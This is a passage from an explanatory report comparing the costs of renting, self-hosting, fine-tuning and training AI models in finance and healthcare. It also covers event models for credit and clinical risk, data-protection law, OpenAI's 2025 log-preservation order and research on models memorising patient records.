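Suppliers charge more for each token a model generates (output) than for each token it is given (input). A firm that rents a model pays less when its usage falls, but most of the cost of owning one is fixed. Owning can therefore be cheaper only at high volume, and only if the model stays useful long enough to recover the fixed costs.

### Training from scratch

Bloomberg's model gives a starting value for *F*. Wu and colleagues sized BloombergGPT to fit a budget of 1.3 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the specialised chips that train and run large models. Denain and Wu (2026) assume that a GPU-hour costs between $1.50 and $3.00 in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. At those prices, Bloomberg's budget comes to about $2 million to $4 million. Those prices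 are for newer chips than Bloomberg's, so Bloomberg may well have paid more at the time.

That pays for the final training run, which produces the finished model. Before that run, a developer trains small versions to test ideas, generates data and abandons some attempts. Denain and Wu estimated the share of research computing that goes to final runs at two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. They could do this because both companies disclosed their research computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI already had an estimate for OpenAI.

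| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Final runs, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $500 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The shares are uncertain because only the total spending comes from company documents. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

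If Bloomberg's final run was also 10% to 23% of its research computing, the whole effort cost between $9 million and $41 million. Applying the three AI companies' ratio to Bloomberg probably overstates the total, because those companies build many models and look for new methods, while Bloomberg built one model and started from code and a design that the makers of BLOOM had published. However, Bloomberg's first two runs failed, and a firm with less experience should expect failures too.

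Staff are an additional cost. The BloombergGPT paper has nine authors. Employing ten specialists for a year would cost $4 million, assuming $400,000 each including overheads. That brings *F* to about $6 million if the firm needs no experiments, and about $45 million if it needs as many as OpenAI. Spread over twelve months, this is $500,000 to $3.75 million a month, excluding hosting.

The money would pay to train a model the size of the one Bloomberg trained in 2022. Matching the leading laboratories would cost far more. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, and current figures are almost certainly higher.

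### Renting

An insurer that reads 10 million pages a year, such as claim forms, invoices and medical reports, would send the model 10 billion input tokens at 1,000 tokens a page. If the model writes 100 tokens for each page, enough for a handful of extracted fields, that adds 1 billion output tokens.

The table gives public list prices as of November 2026 from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, except for GPT-6 Luna, whose price dates from its release in September.

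| Models | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per 1,000 pages | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.15 | $1,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $3 | $30,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $6 | $60,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $12 | $120,000 |

Both companies halve these prices for work that can wait, such as a backlog of invoices. They charge 10% more to keep processing in a particular region.

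The bill depends more on output than on input. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and suppliers bill that reasoning as output. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens a page instead of 100, the yearly cost would rise to $6,000 on the cheapest models and $480,000 on the most expensive. Reading a form shouldn't need that much reasoning, but a firm pays for it if it leaves the reasoning setting at its highest level.

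Even the $120,000 bill is only $10,000 a month. The lowest estimate of *F*, $6 million, would cover it for 50 years.

### Why a model loses value so quickly

No language model stays competitive for anything close to fifty years. GPT-4 overtook BloombergGPT on most tasks almost immediately, then became outdated itself. OpenAI's *Pricing* page still listed GPT-4 in September 2026, at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so processing the insurer's pages would have cost $360,000 a year. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI shut the model down on 23 October. GPT-6 Luna would process the same pages for $1,500 a year.

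Prices for the cheapest models can change abruptly. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens (*Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum). Eight weeks later it released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that the company credited more efficient ways of running the models.

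In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of very hard science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

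This rate says a lot about *L*. Suppose a firm trains a model that is exactly as good as one it could rent for *R* a month. In the first month, owning saves it *R*. A year later the firm could rent the same quality for *R*/13, so by then owning saves only a thirteenth as much. If the price falls smoothly, the savings over the model's whole future add up to

*R* × 12 / ln 13 ≈ 4.7 × *R*

All the rent the firm will ever avoid by training its own model is worth less than five months of rent at the initial price. For the insurer using the most expensive models, where *R* is $10,000, the avoided rent is worth $47,000. Training would have to cost less than that to save money, even if hosting were free.

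Training a model closer to the frontier doesn't help much. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, slowing to about 5-fold a year after two years. A firm that matched the newest models would therefore lose its advantage at the faster rate. Its advantage would shrink more slowly if it matched a two-year-old model, but it could have rented that quality for very little.

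*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a slower fall, using a price index built from 21,024 posted prices and estimates of each model's ability based on benchmark scores. List prices for a given ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. These prices did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, and Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task.

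Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu averages the prices of all models on sale, including many that few careful buyers would choose. Zhu's data also stop before the September price cut. On the question of tasks, his token counts cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, and he accepts that they can't test that estimate.

The decision to train hardly depends on which estimate is right. If prices fall 40% a year, the avoided rent adds up to about 23 months' worth, or roughly $235,000 for this insurer, compared with 4.7 months' worth on Epoch AI's figure. With an *F* of $6 million, the insurer would need to process about 25 times as many pages to break even at the 40% rate, and about 130 times as many on Epoch AI's figure. Both calculations generously assume that $6 million buys a model as good as Claude Fable 5.2.

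For firms that rent, Zhu's more important finding is that the price of any one model fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the improvement came from new models that offered more for similar money. A firm that tests its software against one model and then keeps using that model for three years will miss most of the savings.

### Fine-tuning and continued training

The computing for fine-tuning costs little. Suppose the insurer collects 3,000 old claim letters with the replies staff wrote, and the model goes through them three times in training. If each pair is 2,600 tokens long, like the burst-pipe example, that is about 23 million tokens. On OpenAI's September price list, training cost $1.50 to $25 per million tokens, depending on the model, so the job would cost between $35 and $585. Paying someone $40 an hour to check the examples first, at three minutes each, would cost $6,000.

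Using the tuned model also costs more. OpenAI charged 50% more per token for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 than for the ordinary version. For the two smaller models in that family, it charged twice as much for the fine-tuned version as for the ordinary one.

The larger drawback is that *L* now depends on another company. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and has accepted no new organisations since May 2026. Existing customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027, and their tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models. A firm can still fine-tune an open-weight model on machines it controls, but then it also pays for hosting.

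Continued training falls between fine-tuning and training from scratch. A firm trains an existing open model further on a large amount of raw text from its field, without questions or answers. Xie, Aggarwal and Ahmad (2023), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models*, tried this with Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using 24 billion tokens of financial news and company filings. They called the result FinPythia.

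Training FinPythia took 18 days on one rented machine with eight GPUs, or about 3,500 GPU-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, this is $5,000 to $10,000, several hundred times less than Bloomberg's budget. That comparison overstates the saving, because FinPythia had about a seventh as many parameters as Bloomberg's model and was trained on about a twenty-fourth as much text.

The model's average score on four financial tasks rose from 50.6 to 54.8 out of 100, but its score for judging the tone of posts and headlines about a company fell from 61 to 53. It did about as well as before on general tests.

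Xie and colleagues then tried training on only a tenth of the text. One version used the documents most similar to their target tasks. Another used documents that the model predicted poorly, because these might contain something new, or documents with more varied language. Training on the selected tenth gave better results than training on the whole collection, at about a tenth of the cost, which would be $500 to $1,000. These are 2023 results on a small model that is now far behind, and they don't show that continued training would add much to a strong current one. They do suggest that a firm should select its documents carefully before paying for more computing.

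### When does self-hosting break even?

A firm that downloads an open-weight model avoids *F* almost entirely, and it can swap the model for a better one when one appears, so *L* stops mattering much. What remains is *H*, and the firm saves money once its rental bill would be larger than *H*:

*break-even volume = H / rental price per page*

One machine with eight GPUs at $2.25 an hour each, the middle of Denain and Wu's range, would cost about $13,000 a month running day and night. One engineer at $200,000 a year would add about $17,000 a month, so *H* is about $30,000.

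Hosting a model would break even with renting a middle-priced one, at $3 per 1,000 pages, if the insurer read 10 million pages a month. The break-even would be 2.5 million pages against the most expensive models, at $12. The insurer reads about 830,000 a month, so renting is cheaper in both cases. If the open-weight model it hosted were only as good as the cheapest rented ones, which cost $0.15 per 1,000 pages, the break-even would be 200 million pages a month, far more than one machine could handle.

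How much text a machine can process depends on the model and on how well the engineers set it up. If this one processes 10,000 tokens a second, it can read about 24 million pages a month, though the assumed speed could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The cost per page depends on how much of the time the machine is busy.

| Use of the machine | Pages a month | Cost per 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
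| Busy day and night | 24 million | $1.25 |
| Busy half the time | 12 million | $2.50 |
| Busy in office hours only (40 of 168 hours a week) | 5.7 million | $5.25 |
| The insurer's actual volume | 830,000 | $36 |

A machine that sits idle every night and weekend costs more per page than renting a middle-priced model. The insurer could save up invoices and process them overnight, but suppliers halve their prices for work that can wait, so the price of renting would fall to $1.50.

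A small open-weight model might run ten times as fast on the same machine. At full load, it would cost about 13 cents per 1,000 pages, roughly the same as the cheapest rented models, but a firm would be unlikely to keep the machine that busy.

If the insurer hires the machine by the hour, it needs only about 25 hours a month to process its pages. That costs around $460, well below the $2,500 a month it would pay for a middle-priced rented model. The main expense of self-hosting is the engineer. A large bank that already employs people to run GPUs can add another model at little extra cost, so self-hosting can save it money at volumes where the insurer would lose money.

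Many firms host a model mainly to keep confidential data in-house, and they can use the same figures to work out what that costs. The insurer would spend about $27,500 more to keep a machine of its own running all month than to rent a middle-priced model.

### Agents and growing bills

All of this assumes that the model reads each page once. But an agent rereads everything from its earlier steps each time it decides what to do next, and the firm pays for all of that text again.

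Suppose an agent settles a claim in 20 steps, such as looking up the policy, reading the invoice and checking past claims. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the input, the first call to the model contains 2,000 tokens and the last contains 40,000. The 20 calls total 420,000 input tokens, although the file has only 40,000. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

Suppliers reduce this cost with caching, which means that they store text they have already processed and charge much less to read it again. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, a repeated token costs a twentieth of the normal input price, and a new one costs a quarter more than normal if the customer stores it. If the agent also writes 300 tokens at each step, the claim costs about $0.90 without caching and $0.20 with it. The single burst-pipe reply costs less than one cent on the same model. For a million claims a year, the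 single replies would cost $8,400, while the agent would cost about $200,000 with caching or $900,000 without it.

The cost of running agents is the best argument against treating rental cost as trivial, and it also lowers the break-even point for self-hosting. At $0.20 a claim, self-hosting with a machine and engineer for $30,000 a month breaks even at about 150,000 claims a month, compared with over 3.5 million single replies. A large insurer could handle that many claims, so self-hosting could save it money if an open-weight model does the job as reliably. Training from scratch still looks hopeless, because agents depend on strong models more than simple reading does, and strong models are expensive to train.

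JPMorgan, the largest American bank, has begun to watch this cost. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026) reports that on 14 July the bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said staff should "use the right model for the right purpose" and be smart about open-source models where they fit. His example was summarising an analyst's report, which doesn't need the most expensive model. At current prices, summarising a 20-page report costs about 18 cents on Claude Fable 5.2 and less than a quarter of a cent on Claude Haiku 5.5.

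In the same remarks, Barnum called JPMorgan's spending on tokens in the first half of 2026 "a trivial number" and said it would not be financially meaningful this year, though the bank was forecasting a marked acceleration in the second half. JPMorgan has around 1,000 uses of AI in development. So one of the heaviest users in banking was worried about the growth of its bill but not yet about its size. Barnum's comment on open source was advice to staff about choosing models, and it is not evidence that the bank has moved work to its own machines to save money.

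### Integration, review and staff

Whichever option a firm chooses, it needs people to connect the model to its systems, and their work often costs more than the model. Four engineers working for six months at $200,000 a year each cost $400,000, more than the insurer would pay in three years for its most expensive rental option. This work costs the insurer about the same whether it rents or hosts, so it doesn't favour either. The expense is why some firms prefer a finished product that costs more per page.

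Firms have to repeat some of that work whenever the model changes. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release, and a firm that built on it has had to test a replacement and adjust its prompts. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before shutting down its main models. Testing each new model takes staff time, which reduces the savings from switching that Zhu's figures imply.

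Review is usually the largest running cost. If a claims handler paid $40 an hour spends three minutes checking the burst-pipe reply, the check costs $2, while the model's part costs at most 3.4 cents. Halving the token price would save the insurer at most 1.7 cents per reply, but a draft that the handler can check in two minutes would save 67 cents.

The same logic can justify the most expensive model. Moving the insurer's 10 million pages from the $3 models to the $12 ones adds $90,000 a year. At a minute a page, that would pay staff to check 135,000 pages, so the more expensive model pays for itself if it cuts the number of pages they check by 1.35% of the total. A firm can learn whether it will only by measuring errors on its own documents, because list prices and public benchmarks don't show how much checking its staff would avoid.

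The cost of using scarce staff is harder to include in the formula. A mid-sized insurer may have five people who could do this work. If they spend a year training a model, they can't spend that time connecting rented models to the claims system, and the delay could easily cost more than the computing.

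## When do these firms train models of their own?

When financial and healthcare companies train a model from scratch, they usually build an event model, which learns from sequences of recorded events, such as card payments or diagnoses, instead of from text. This is because a bank that trains its own language model competes with suppliers who release a better one every few months. It has no such competitors when it trains on its own customers' payments, because nobody else has those records. The same is true of patients' medical histories.

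### From a bank statement to a risk score

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million customers, calls its event model nuFormer. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Your Spending Needs Attention*, explain how the bank turns each payment into a short row of tokens. One token records whether money came in or went out, another puts the amount into one of 21 bands, and three more give the month, day and weekday. Ordinary word fragments spell out the description. Three lines of a statement might look like this (the band numbers are invented):

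| Payment | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Salary of 2,400, Monday 2 March | in · band 18 · March · 2 · Monday · sal · ary |
| Supermarket, 38, Wednesday 4 March | out · band 8 · March · 4 · Wednesday · super · market |
| Streaming subscription, 10, Friday 6 March | out · band 5 · March · 6 · Friday · stream · ing |

One payment takes about 55 tokens when written as ordinary text with field names. Nubank's format needs roughly a quarter of that, so the model can process about 160 payments at once instead of 37. The longer history helps because money trouble often builds up over months.

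Training then works as it does for a language model. The model receives the tokens up to some point and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it has reached "Friday" in the last row and gives "stream" a probability of 20%, the training program calculates a penalty of about 1.6, the negative logarithm of that probability, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. At a probability of 60%, the penalty would be 0.5. Over about 500 billion tokens, the model learns patterns such as when salaries arrive and which bills follow them, and nobody has to label the data.

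Nubank produces a credit score in a second stage. After processing the last payment, the model produces a list of up to 1,024 numbers that condenses the customer's history. Nubank feeds this list into another network, together with 291 conventional facts about the customer, such as average spending and credit-bureau scores. It trains the model and this network together on 203 million past cases where it knows whether the customer was 65 days late on a payment six months later.

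Other companies vary the method. Visa's model predicts the time until the next payment, its amount, the merchant and the type of merchant. Visa can also train it on fraud labels at the same time. Revolut, a British financial-technology company, hides parts of a customer's history and trains its model to fill them in.

A patient's record becomes a sequence in much the same way. A hospital stay might become "admission, chest pain, blood test taken, two hours pass, test result in band 27 of 30, aspirin ordered, discharge". Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, records the taking of a test and its result as separate events, so that its model never learns from a result before the doctors had it. Epic's model also needs no second network, because it can continue the sequence itself. To estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, it generates 80 possible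 futures. If 12 of them contain a new admission, the estimated risk is 15%.

### What the companies measured

Most of the results use AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person who defaults (or falls ill) a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Model | Training data | Weights | Compared with | Result |
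|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuFormer (Nubank) | About 500 billion tokens of transactions | 330 million | The bank's existing credit model | AUC 1.25% higher |
| TransactionGPT (Visa) | 100 million short payment histories | 10 million, plus look-up tables | Visa's fraud model in use | 22.5% better on an in-house measure |
| PRAGMA (Revolut) | 24 billion events from 26 million customers | 1 billion | A separate model for each task | Credit AUC 12.4% higher; 65% more fraud caught |
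| Curiosity (Epic) | 756 billion tokens of patient histories | 4.3 billion | A model trained only to predict readmission | AUC 0.799 against 0.719 |

The gains in the last column, such as Nubank's 1.25% and Revolut's 12.4%, can't be ranked because each company chose its own measure and comparison model. Nubank's gain would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.81, and the bank says it is three times the gain it usually sees from a successful new model. The gain persisted in data from the six months after the training period, and Nubank now uses nuFormer for credit decisions on all its customers in one market. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) tested Revolut's model only on past data and reported only relative changes, so outsiders can't tell how good the older models were.

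Visa's researchers describe their model in *TransactionGPT* (2025). Given a card's recent payments, the version built on payment data alone picked the correct next merchant from three million possibilities more than 30% of the time.

The payments company Stripe has published much less. It announced that a model trained on tens of billions of transactions had raised its detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. In these attacks, criminals try out stolen card numbers with small payments. The figure is the company's own and covers one kind of fraud.

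Epic trains its models on Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records from 310 health systems. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, tested the first generation, then called Comet, on 78 tasks against models built for each task. Comet did better on four of five tests of predicting flare-ups of a chronic illness. In predicting a first diagnosis, it did better on one of six tests by AUC, but on all six by a measure better suited to rare events. It did worse on every test of predicting later diagnoses in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the team could not explain why.

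*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, November 2026) describes a successor with four times as many weights. The new model covers children and can predict deaths, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.94 depending on the setting. On the older tasks, errors in predicting laboratory values fell by 18% to 46%, but the average error in predicting how long a patient would stay in hospital only fell from 2.85 days to 2.77.

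Epic's staff wrote most of this work, with colleagues from several university hospitals, and no outside group seems to have published a test of Curiosity. Nagarathnam and colleagues themselves call for checks at individual hospitals and trials on future patients. Such checks can reveal serious weaknesses. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) cites an outside evaluation of a proprietary sepsis model, installed at many hospitals, that had an AUC of 0.63 and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

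### Do decision trees do just as well?

Many data scientists would object that none of this is necessary. The usual tool for such data is a gradient-boosted tree model, such as LightGBM. It consists of many small flow charts of yes-or-no questions, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Its input is a table with one row per person and columns that analysts design by hand, such as "late payments in the past year".

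Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, tested this objection by predicting eight outcomes from a public set of patient records. Their simple approach counted how often each of 388 groups of diagnoses and drugs appeared in a patient's record and gave the counts to LightGBM or a similar tool. They compared it with CLMBR, an event model pretrained on patient records, and with a pipeline in which a language model summarised the record for a second model to score. The counting methods had the highest AUC on five of the eight tasks, the language-model pipeline on three and the event model on none. When the team used each patient's latest visit instead of the earliest, the event model did best on one of seven tasks.

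These results should worry anyone planning a modest event model. They are weaker evidence against Epic's model because earlier models such as CLMBR were trained on narrower data, as Waxler and colleagues point out.

Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*. They trained event models on the hospital claims of 2.3 million patients and used them to predict two diseases and two drug prescriptions. The best event model predicted all four better than LightGBM, according to a measure suited to rare outcomes. But the team gave each method at most 1,000 labelled patients to learn from, which favours a model that has already learned from millions of unlabelled ones. A hospital with plenty of labelled cases might see a smaller difference.

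The finance companies' own experiments support part of the objection. In a smaller test at Nubank, the hand-made columns alone beat the event model alone, with AUCs 0.96% and 2.83% below that of the two combined, respectively. At Visa, versions without the roughly 400 hand-made columns did 87% to 90% worse than the system in use. One version with both the columns and payment history improved on that system by 7.3%, but a model that looked at a single payment with no history improved on it by 7.7%. Adding history helped only after Visa's researchers redesigned how the model combines it with the columns.

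So a firm can reasonably expect some gain from adding an event model to its existing data work, but the model is unlikely to replace that work. It may also save analysts some effort. Many of Nubank's hand-made columns describe payments that the model now processes directly, and the bank found it could drop 90% of these redundant columns without losing accuracy.

### Why event models can pay

The cost formula gives a different answer for event models, partly because they are much smaller. Revolut trained its largest model on 32 GPUs for about two weeks, or roughly 10,750 GPU-hours, compared with Bloomberg's 1.3 million. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, Revolut's training run would cost $16,000 to $32,000. Visa's best design needed 480 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,000. These figures leave out failed experiments and staff.

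On some tasks, models also stop improving at a small size, so a firm doesn't have to match anyone else's spending. In the Japanese study, drug predictions levelled off at 11 million weights, and stopping there saved 178 hours of training. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, reports that Revolut's gain at spotting recurring payments barely changed across a hundredfold increase in model size. Revolut's credit model kept improving as it grew, so a firm has to test several sizes.

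A rented or open-weight language model is a poor substitute for a firm's own model. Nubank tried two small open-weight Qwen language models in place of its own. They did slightly worse and took 3.7 and 9 times as long to train. Visa fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, to predict the type of merchant a customer would pay next. Visa's own model for the task, with 56 million weights, predicted better and answered in 0.27 milliseconds, compared with 85 for Llama 2. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and a current model might predict better, but speed matters when a fraud check has to finish before a payment goes through. Another Visa event model, *TREASURE* (2025), has only three layers and is fast enough to score payments live.

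An event model goes out of date because customers change, not because a supplier releases a better one. Revolut trained on only 25 months of data, since older events reflect products and habits that no longer exist. Nubank continuously compares new payments with those from the training period. Its automated checks also found that when customers repaid "buy now, pay later" purchases early, the system changed the date on the original transaction, which leaked information about the future into the training data. Finding such faults takes skilled staff, who are the main cost.

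Running the model costs more than training it. Nubank scores all its customers every day, which takes 60 GPUs about five hours. At the same GPU prices, that comes to between $160,000 and $330,000 a year.

Large lenders can recover these costs easily. Suppose a lender has $10 billion in card debt and writes off 4% of it, or $400 million, a year. A better model that avoided 1% of those losses would save $4 million a year, about the cost of the ten specialists assumed earlier for training a language model. At the same rates, a lender with $500 million in card debt would save $200,000, enough for one engineer. The 1% is an assumption, because a gain in AUC can't be converted directly into money saved.

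This helps explain why companies that pool data from many customers, such as Visa, Stripe and Epic, build so many of these models. A small bank or a single hospital is more likely to get an event model from its payment processor or record supplier than to train one.

### Small language models for narrow jobs

Some firms also build small language models for narrow, repetitive tasks, such as routing requests to the right system or larger model, sorting letters by claim code, and turning plain-language questions into database queries.

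Cost is no longer a strong reason for these firms to train their own models, since the cheapest rented models would sort a million messages of 500 tokens each for about $50. Speed is a better reason, because a model that routes messages has to run before anything else can start. Firms may also want to keep confidential text in-house or improve accuracy, as with the small labeller that beat GPT-4 at finding names.

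Bloomberg's Terminal assistant uses some small in-house models, and it shows users the query it ran in Bloomberg's own query language. A small model would suit the task of writing these queries, because a program can check whether they run, but Bloomberg's Wayne Barlow did not tell A-Team Insight which model writes them. A firm that wants a small model for a task like this can usually fine-tune an open-weight one.

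### Hospitals and banks that trained larger language models

A few hospitals have trained language models on their own clinical notes, mainly as research. The University of Florida trained GatorTron, and NYU Langone trained NYUTron. Aratake and colleagues cite both as evidence that results on clinical text keep improving as models grow. That trend puts hospitals that train their own models at a disadvantage, since they can't match the big laboratories' spending.

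*The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (2023) reviewed more than 80 models trained on medical records, including text models, and found that the usual tests showed little about whether the models would be useful to a health system.

For general language work, NYU Langone turned to an outside model, and its clinicians now put their questions to a private GPT system. This doesn't mean that NYUTron failed, because it was built to predict outcomes from notes, not to answer questions.

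Some financial groups have gone much further. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, trained GigaChat, which is strongest in Russian, and Ant Group, the Chinese company behind Alipay, trained the Ling family of open-weight models. Both have reasons that most banks lack, including a national interest in models that don't depend on American suppliers. They are also technology companies that offer AI services to others, so outside customers can help pay for training.

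## How is confidential data protected when someone else built the model?

Nubank can score its customers with its own event model without sharing their payment data with an AI company. Most document work can't be done this way. When the home insurer rents a model to answer the burst-pipe letter, it sends the policyholder's address, her claim history and her father's disability to someone else's computers. The insurer remains responsible for what happens to that information.

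### What the law requires

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs identifiable patient information held by health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the companies that handle it for them, known as business associates. Before a hospital sends patient records to an AI supplier, the two must sign a business associate agreement. The agreement sets out what the supplier may do with the records and requires it to protect them, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same duties. When the contract ends, the supplier must return or destroy the records where feasible.

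The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 covers American financial institutions, including banks and insurers. A bank may pass customers' personal information to a supplier that works for it, but the Act limits what the supplier may do with it. Rules made under the Act require the bank to run a security programme and to require its suppliers, by contract, to run one too.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in any industry. A supplier that processes data for a firm must have a written contract and may act only on the firm's documented instructions. Health data gets extra protection, and people can ask a firm to erase their data in many circumstances. A firm needs a recognised legal basis to send data outside the European Economic Area.

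Some countries go further for financial data. Under Swiss law, bank staff and agents can be imprisoned for up to three years for deliberately disclosing client information. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store payment data only in India, which can rule out suppliers whose servers are elsewhere.

HIPAA, Gramm-Leach-Bliley and the GDPR all let a firm use an outside model, and none requires the supplier to store nothing. A hospital can lawfully let a supplier keep prompts for 30 days if their agreement covers it. Many firms ask for stricter terms, partly because these laws protect people's information but do little to protect a firm's own secrets, such as how it prices a risk.

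### Storage, and the court order of 2025

The simplest leak comes from a copy that the supplier keeps. When a clerk sends a letter to a rented model, the supplier's computers process it, and the supplier logs both the letter and the reply. A thief, a careless employee or a court can then get access to the text.

OpenAI normally deletes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. The New York Times, which is suing the company for copyright infringement, wanted those logs preserved as possible evidence. On 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on 26 June (Gülen 2025, *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*). OpenAI's customers were not parties to the case, and many had chosen the company partly because of its deletion policy.

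According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the preservation order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement. Two weeks after issuing the order, the judge clarified that it excluded ChatGPT Enterprise. API customers with zero data retention were more securely protected, because OpenAI had never logged their text and so had nothing to preserve.

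If a firm sent 10,000 letters a day through an ordinary API account, OpenAI would usually have held the last 300,000. By the time its duty to keep them ended on 26 September, it would have held about 1.7 million, including those already in the logs when the order arrived.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to keep preserving logs, but OpenAI must keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also go on preserving logs for accounts linked to web domains that the publishers named. OpenAI said in October 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data, and that it was not sharing the data with anyone at that time.

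A supplier can promise in a contract to delete text after 30 days, but a court order overrides that promise, and OpenAI's policy had always made an exception for legal duties. A supplier that never stores the text has much less to hand over. A court could in principle order a supplier to start storing it, though this court did not.

### Training on customers' text

A supplier that stores customers' text can also train a model on it, and the model might then reproduce part of a customer's document when another user types something similar.

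This fear led to the first bans. In May 2023, Lopatto's *Big Tech is already warning us about AI privacy problems* listed Bank of America, Citi, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan among the companies restricting ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI could train on a user's ChatGPT prompts unless the user opted out.

OpenAI now trains on business customers' data only if they opt in, and Anthropic states that it has never trained on such data without explicit permission. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some security specialists still worry that a supplier can learn from how customers use a model without training on their text. A firm can't easily check this from outside, so it has to rely on the contract, on audits and on the commercial damage a supplier would suffer if it were caught cheating.

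### Models that repeat patients' records

A firm can create the same problem for itself by training a model on its own files. The evidence is clearest for clinical notes. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued the training of Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices. The notes still contained names and dates. The researchers then posed as snoopers who knew different amounts about a patient and asked the model to write that patient's note.

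Someone who knew only public facts about a patient, such as age, marital status and occupation, got almost no copied text from the model and could guess diagnoses no better than chance. But when given the details found on an appointment reminder (the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice), the model reproduced text from its training notes in 95.9% of attempts. The copied passages came from an average of 2.8 different notes about the same patient. The output also revealed sensitive diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.91 for telling patients who had had an abortion from those who had not, and 0.82 for HIV.

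Some of this copying was harmless. Ronaghi and colleagues counted any run of 30 matching tokens, about 22 words, as copied, and 36% of the copied tokens were standard phrases such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. They had also chosen patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis to find out how bad a leak could be. But the remaining 64% may have revealed something about a patient, which matters because many people see appointment reminders.

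Clinical notes are particularly prone to being memorised because doctors copy text from one note to the next. The training data had about 14 notes per patient, so many sentences appeared several times, and earlier research had found that models memorise repeated text more readily. Fine-tuning usually repeats its examples too, so an insurer that tunes a model on old claim letters should expect some of the same risk.

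Event models seem to leak less. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on de-identified hospital records in the form of medical codes. They gave the model part of a patient's record, without any codes that pointed directly to a sensitive condition, and generated hundreds of possible continuations. They flagged the patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained the condition.

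| What the snooper knows | AUC, infectious disease | AUC, substance abuse | AUC, mental health | Patients flagged, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and similar facts | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0 |
| First 10 codes of the record | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 63 |
| First 20 codes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 60 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 387 |

With 50 codes, the model was right about 72% of the patients it flagged for a mental health condition, but it found only 11% of those who had one.

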